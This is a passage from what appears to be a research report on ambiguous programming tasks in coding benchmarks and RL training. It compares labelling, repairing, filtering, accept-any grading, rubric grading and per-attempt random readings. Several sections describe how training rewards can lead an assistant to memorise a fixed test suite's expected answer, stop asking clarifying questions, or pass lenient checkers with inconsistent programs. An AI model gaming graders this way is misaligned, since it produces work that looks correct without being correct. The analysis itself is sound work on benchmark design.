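Letting the simulated user say "either is fine" makes it more honest, but if the test suite stays the same, that answer never makes up for a penalty for asking questions. A designer who allows this reply therefore also has to change how the tests treat the interpretations that remain after it.

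None of these five studies tests a simulated user that can say it has no preference, and none shows an assistant extracting a reference solution in collaborative coding. ColBench would be a natural place to study both. A researcher could train one assistant with ColBench's usual simulated user, which reads the code, and another with a user that works from a brief, then have people test both assistants' questions on new tasks.

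## How task designers can label, repair, filter or regrade ambiguous tasks

If a simulated user can answer "Either is fine", the grader must accept either program. Designers have to make the description, the simulated user and the tests consistent, and they can only do that once they know what kind of task they have.

### Five labels

The five labels below are a proposal. They combine distinctions that existing benchmarks make, although no benchmark seems to use exactly this set.

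| Label | What settles the reading | Example based on MBPP/294 | Suitable grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The description | The description asks for the largest integer and rules out decimals | One hidden suite |
| Settled by context | Code, tests or documents that the assistant can see | An existing test expects 7.5 from [3, 7.5] | One hidden suite |
| Settled by asking | A user who has a preference and can explain it | The numbers are prices, and the user wants the highest price | A hidden suite that matches the user's preference |
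| Open | Nothing, and the user doesn't mind | The user's lists contain only names and whole ages | Any valid reading passes |
| Defective | Nothing the assistant can see or ask about, yet the tests insist on one answer | Nobody answers questions, and a test expects 3 from [3, 7.5, 'b'] | None until someone repairs the task |

The last four examples can all use the original sentence about the maximum of a mixed list, with only the surrounding code, the user or the tests changed. A label therefore applies to the combination of prompt, code, user and tests, so a designer who enlarges the test suite has to check the labels again.

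A task with several valid interpretations is "settled by asking" if the user cares which one is chosen, and "open" if not. A task with missing information, such as a discount whose threshold only the user knows, can also be "settled by asking". A task whose tests contradict its description is defective, whether or not there is a user to ask.

A function's specification can be clear about text inputs, ambiguous about decimals and defective in the error message it requires, so each doubtful point needs its own label. It helps to store the competing interpretations with each label, along with an input that distinguishes them and the evidence used to choose between them. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), records who proposes a test's input, who determines the expected output and what validates that output.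 Task designers could record the same information. For the enlarged test suite of MBPP/294, it is likely that a language model or a mutation program proposed the inputs, the reference solution determined the expected outputs and nothing validated them.

### Fault codes and the inferability rule

Benchmark builders already have ways to judge whether a test is fair. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built the Foresight-SWE benchmark from pairs of pull requests in which the later one repairs a defect the earlier one introduced. A language model reads each pair and codes the later tests as A if it finds no problem, and otherwise as the first of B1 to B11 that applies.

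Code B2 covers names, error messages and output values that come from the patch but can't be derived from the problem. B4 is called AMBIGUOUS_SPEC, but it covers tasks that lack expected behaviour, steps to reproduce a bug, or acceptance criteria. B11 covers pull requests that fix several independent issues. By these definitions, pylint-4551 would get B2 for its function name, and sympy-18199 would probably get B11.

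There is no separate code for genuine ambiguity. If a test for MBPP/294 expects 3 from [3, 7.5, 'b'], B2 could apply because the 3 comes from the solution, and B4 could apply because the task doesn't specify how to handle decimals. The model stops at B2, so the record would omit the ambiguity. One fault is enough to reject a task, but a designer needs to know every fault to repair it. There is also no code for a task worth keeping under a different grading rule.

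Foresight-SWE also shows why models' failures shouldn't decide the label. In one task, the agent had to change the order of two steps in a library that builds classes. One step called a user-supplied function, often a generator, whose output Python can read only once. All eleven models wrote changes that made the library read it twice, although one extra line of code prevents this. Under TestJack's rule, an unstated requirement is ambiguous if most models skip it, so this one might count as ambiguous. But engineers wouldn't defend a change that silently loses users' data, so "settled by context" is the better label.

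*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for its 300 programming tasks in ten languages other than English. A solver must be able to infer every tested behaviour from the instruction, the input data or common knowledge in the country concerned. Common knowledge here means knowledge familiar to ordinary adults or programmers in that country, and a task that touches on law or medicine must cite or attach the exact reference.

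Hidden tests can cover some cases that the instruction doesn't list. For example, one task requires line breaks that follow Czech typographic rules, and its instruction includes a few examples and a warning that other patterns apply. Testing the unlisted patterns is fair because the rules form a finite set that a programmer can implement in full. By contrast, German VAT rates have too many legislated exceptions for any general rule, so the instruction for a task about them includes the date and the list of products.

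In terms of the five labels, the inferability rule admits tasks that are clear or settled by context, which makes sense for a benchmark in which the assistant has nobody to ask. However, hindsight can influence a reviewer's judgment of what is inferable. A reviewer who has seen the integer check in MBPP/294 may feel that a reader could infer it, and that reading is defensible. The reviewer should also have to confirm that no rival reading is inferable.

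Finding a competing interpretation can take some effort. Dai and colleagues would have missed one of the two readings of HumanEval/154 if they had relied on a vote among the model's direct translations.

### Why designers have to keep the labels

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses, the tools and prompts around a model, on tasks from a private suite of 256. Roughly 30 of the suite's 179 repository tasks import exact internal names, which lowers the pass rate however well the assistant works. Nobody kept the per-task labels, so Arjmandi couldn't run the planned sensitivity analysis, which would have shown whether these tasks favoured one harness.

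In the study, Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate on 61 repository tasks was 9.0 percentage points lower with Anthropic's own harness than with a neutral one, a difference of five or six tasks. If the 30 affected tasks were spread evenly over the suite, about ten of them would be among the 61, enough in principle to create the difference or hide a larger one. Arjmandi could have checked this if the task list had a column marking the affected tasks.

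### Rewriting the description

When a description and its tests don't match, a designer can change either. *GameDevBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-development tasks, gives the example of a test that requires the text "Destroy 5 ships 00/05" when the instruction only asks for formatted text. It suggests stating the format in the instruction or making the test accept any reasonable format.

Stating the missing requirement is often easy. One of the DeepSWE tasks that Yao and colleagues call underspecified has entries such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`, where the part after the colon tells a program where to write its output. The prompt doesn't specify what to do if the file path contains a colon. The reference solution allows such paths, but many of the models' programs don't. Yao and colleagues suggest adding to the prompt that the program should split each entry only at its first colon.

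SpecFix, a system built by Jia and colleagues, automates such repairs. It selects the largest group of sampled programs that agrees with every example in the description. If no group agrees, it repairs one of the programs until that program does. It then gives a language model the wanted and unwanted behaviours and asks for the smallest change to the description's wording that distinguishes them.

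One description that SpecFix repaired originally read "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 10% of samples, DeepSeek-V3 performed both steps in order, as the example required, and in the rest it swapped the case of consonants only. After SpecFix added the word "Additionally", every sample was correct. Across the two benchmarks, repairs raised the first-attempt pass rate by 33.66% on the rewritten descriptions and by 4.3 percentage points overall. Repairs made with one model also helped other models, which suggests that they improve the text itself rather than just tailor it to one model.

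These repairs work best when an example in the description already contains the answer. The original assertions of MBPP/294 don't contain it. If all the sampled programs count decimals as numbers, SpecFix finds one group that agrees with every example and leaves the description alone. If the programs split and most of them count decimals, it rewrites the description to include decimals, while the hidden test still expects 3 from [3, 7.5, 'b']. Given how SpecFix works, the repair would then turn an ambiguous description into one that contradicts its tests. A designer can prevent this by checking each rewrite against the reference solution.

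For *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), people added a list of requirements to each task, based on the reference solution and the tests. The requirements describe behaviour without prescribing how to implement it. People also gave the names of any classes and functions that the tests depend on, which would have been enough to fix the import problem in pylint-4551.

Adding these requirements took human work on 1,865 tasks, and it can introduce new mistakes. The table-of-contents task comes from this benchmark, and OpenAI's audit still found many of the public tasks broken. The requirements also change what the benchmark measures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified, and they call the setting without the requirements "potentially interesting".

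Thorough descriptions of whole applications become very long. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a specification for each of 165 programs from its tests. Other agents then wrote an implementation and a new test suite from the specification. An analysis attributed each failure to the agents' work or to the specification, and an agent corrected the specification where it was at fault. The researchers repeated this until they attributed fewer than 5% of the failures in the generated tests to the specification.

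The best agent's implementations then passed 92.7% of the reference tests, so the specifications were fairly precise. But the median specification was more than 5,600 words long, and 34 instances still needed manual corrections. The loop can also miss an ambiguity if the agents choose the reading that the tests are based on, because then no test fails.

Even a short rewrite of a task description can leave it ambiguous. Suppose the new description of MBPP/294 asks for "the largest integer, ignoring every other item". Python treats `True` as an integer equal to 1, so the reference solution returns `True` for `[0, True, 'b']`. A reader who doesn't think of `True` as a number would return 0.

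### Removing the task

Removing a doubtful task takes less work than rewriting it. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that allows several correct outputs and therefore needs a custom checker. Patel and colleagues removed 323 of 815 tasks when they checked their generated descriptions. Some of those descriptions revealed too much about the solution or the later defect, and others gave an agent too little information to pass the tests, but the total doesn't separate the two. Kim and colleagues rejected about 25% of the tasks they reviewed because they couldn't make them valid and realistic with reasonable effort.

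The case for removing tasks is strongest when their tests are plainly wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a training experiment that added problems whose tests nobody could verify or whose official solution failed the tests. Performance got worse, and the proposed explanation is that the model had learned to avoid correct algorithms that it later needed. The same thing could happen when tests reject a valid reading, but the experiment doesn't show that, because rejecting the official solution is a much cruder fault than accepting the integer reading and rejecting the number reading.

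If a filter removes tasks on which models disagree, the remaining tasks may still be ambiguous to people, even if those models interpret them the same way.

### Accepting any valid reading

Programming contests have long had problems with more than one correct output. For example, a problem might give the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and ask for any two numbers that add up to 5. Both "1 4" and "2 3" are correct, so comparing a program's output with a single stored answer would reject some correct programs.

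Contest organisers use a checker, or special judge, a small program that reads the input, the reference output and the contestant's output, and determines whether the contestant's output is acceptable. Here it would check that both numbers are in the list and that they add up to 5. *ScaleBox* (2026), a system for testing generated code, saves time by first comparing the output with the reference and running the checker only if they differ.

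Writing checkers is error-prone. *CodeContests+* (2025) used a language-model agent to write them, and the agent made most of its mistakes on problems with several solutions, more often by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) adds a second stage in which a model reviews the finished checker. On a sample of 700 problems, that review mainly led to stricter validity checks and more reasonable error tolerances, so the first drafts had evidently accepted too much. Designers therefore have to test whether a checker rejects correct answers as well as whether it accepts wrong ones.

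An ordinary checker judges each test separately. That works when a problem allows any of several answers on each test, but it can pass a program that switches between readings of an ambiguous task. Suppose a program for MBPP/294 finds the first number in the list and returns the maximum of the items of that type. It returns 3 for [3, 7.5, 'b'] and 7.5 for [7.5, 3, 'b']. The integer reading gives 3 for both lists and the number reading gives 7.5 for both, so the checker would accept each answer, even though reordering the list changes the program's "maximum".

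The difference is the order of two conditions. Let *Q* be the submitted program, *T* the test inputs and *P_i* a correct program for interpretation *i*.

- **Separate checks:** for every *x* in *T* there is some *i* with *Q(x)* = *P_i(x)*.
- **Accept-any grading:** there is some *i* such that *Q(x)* = *P_i(x)* for every *x* in *T*.

If a task has two readings and three inputs that distinguish them, tests that accept either reading's result on each input separately accept 2³ = 8 patterns of results. Only two of those patterns follow one reading throughout.

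The grader can run the submitted program once on each input and compare the results with a separate set of expected results for each interpretation. The program passes if it matches any one set completely. In scikit-learn-14520, an engineer could either make a useless option work or deprecate it, so the grader would have two small test suites. One would check that the option works, and the other would check for a deprecation warning without requiring exact wording.

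The extra computing is small, but somebody has to write the reference programs and decide which readings deserve one. Contest problems usually include a note that any valid solution is accepted, but an ambiguous description gives no sign that it has more than one reading. The tests still reject any valid reading the designer overlooks. If the designer is too generous and accepts the reading of MBPP/294 that compares values as text, an assistant can pass with a function that returns 9 as the maximum of [9, 10].

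The number of readings also grows quickly. With two ways to treat decimals and two ways to treat a list with no eligible number, there are already four programs to write.

### Grading by rubric

For larger tasks, nobody could write a test suite for every acceptable solution. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 deliberately underspecified tasks and grades them with hidden rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria, with a median of 22 per task. A language model reads the assistant's transcript, inspects and runs the code, and judges each criterion, using test results as only part of its evidence.

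Heiner and colleagues publish an invented criterion instead of a real one to protect the benchmark. In it, a user wants a server to acknowledge failed messages from business partners as if they had succeeded, so that the partners stop resending them. The grader must "judge the outcome, not the route". A response passes if it ensures that no failed message is lost, for example by storing each one before acknowledging it, or if it follows the request and warns the user that messages may be lost.

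Unlike hidden tests, a rubric can also give credit for telling the user which interpretation the assistant chose. In one of the real tasks, a user asked for a way to split donations between organisations. The app already had one, but Claude Opus 5.5 built another, with 267 passing tests. The rubric gives credit for pointing out the existing feature and asking what the user needs. But nobody answers questions during an attempt, so the assistant can ask only in its final report, which ends the attempt. The grading therefore can't cover what the assistant does with the answer.

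*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives a smaller example. The issue behind django-16667 reports a crash on an out-of-range year, but the test requires a specific return value that the issue doesn't mention. The paper's rubric accepts another way of handling the crash, which the test rejects.

Experienced engineers have to write the rubrics, and Heiner and colleagues also ran many attempts by several agents to check that each rubric covered the range of responses. The graders' verdicts are less certain than test results. In a study of 293 verdicts, three candidate graders agreed with an engineer 85% to 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did. The study didn't include GPT-6 Sol, the model that now does the grading.

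An attempt has to satisfy every criterion of the two highest severities, about six per task. If each verdict had an independent 85% chance of matching the engineer's, all six would match only 38% of the time. Disagreements are probably not independent, and not every one changes the final result, but this is still a reason to be cautious about using such a score as a terminal reward. Heiner and colleagues store the verdict on every criterion, so they can apply a new scoring rule without grading the work again.

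### Drawing a new reading for each attempt

If users do care which program they get, a designer can vary the correct answer. Before each attempt at MBPP/294, the training system would randomly choose the number or the integer reading, then give the simulated user a brief and select a hidden test suite to match. The assistant would see the same description every time.

The two briefs could look like this:

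- **Number reading:** "The list has product names and prices, and I need the highest price."
- **Integer reading:** "The whole numbers are order numbers and the decimals are prices. I need the highest order number."

Both users can explain what they want without having seen any code. Remembering an earlier attempt doesn't help, because the correct answer may have changed.

No published experiment seems to have tried this proposal. CAPA comes close in one respect. Xu and colleagues instruct the simulated user to write a message that has several valid readings, even though the user knows the exact rules. But each CAPA user has a fixed habit, so the correct reading never changes for that user.

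Each reading needs its own brief, program and suite, and the designer has to decide how often to sample it. If 97% of real users want decimals to count, sampling each reading half the time would teach the assistant to ask a question that hardly anyone needs. The designer should sample readings in proportion to real users' preferences, which someone would have to measure.

The system should also draw separately for each attempt in a group that GRPO compares. In the earlier group, seven attempts make the same guess and one asks at a small penalty. If all eight share one draw, the average advantage of asking is about −0.26, so the average update still discourages it. If each attempt has its own draw, the seven guesses usually include both successes and failures, and the average advantage of asking rises to about +0.73. These figures follow from the formula if the code has no bugs, but only a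 training run could confirm the effect.

### What each rule teaches

The table shows the expected reward for MBPP/294 under different rules if the code is correct, again with *m* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05. In the rows where the description or the assistant's memory determines the interpretation, *m* is effectively 1.

| Rule | Answering at once | Asking first | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
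| Fixed suite, already memorised | 1.00 | 0.95 | Recalling the author's choice |
| Rewritten, clear description | 1.00 | 0.95 | Following the description |
| Accept-any grading | 1.00 | 0.95 | Choosing any valid reading |
| New reading for each attempt | 0.50 | 0.90 | Asking, then following the answer |

When a task is new to the assistant, a fixed test suite gives the same reward as the approach in the table's last row. With repeated attempts, though, the assistant can learn which interpretation the fixed suite tests and stop asking for clarification. Only choosing the interpretation at random for each attempt preserves the incentive to ask.

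Accept-any grading stops penalising valid programs. It also removes the pressure towards semantic collapse, because every valid reading earns the same reward, but it doesn't reward variety. If clarifying questions are penalised, the assistant learns not to ask them, which is right for open tasks, where any valid reading will do. But if the user wants order numbers and not prices, accept-any grading would teach the assistant to deliver either one without checking.

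A training set can contain both tasks with a redrawn reading, where the user has a preference, and open tasks with accept-any grading, where the user has none. Asking gains 0.40 on the first kind and loses 0.05 on the second. If the assistant can't tell them apart in advance, asking is still better on average when the user has a preference in more than one in nine of these tasks. If the description or the project gives some clue about the user's purpose, the assistant could learn to ask more selectively.

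If designers remove every ambiguous task, the description or the project always determines the correct interpretation of the remaining tasks. Asking which interpretation is correct can't raise the score on these tasks, and it lowers the score if questions are penalized, so training doesn't reinforce asking. Tasks with missing information could still teach the assistant to ask for an absent fact, such as the threshold for a discount, but they would give it little practice in noticing that a sentence that looks complete, like the one in MBPP/294, has two interpretations.
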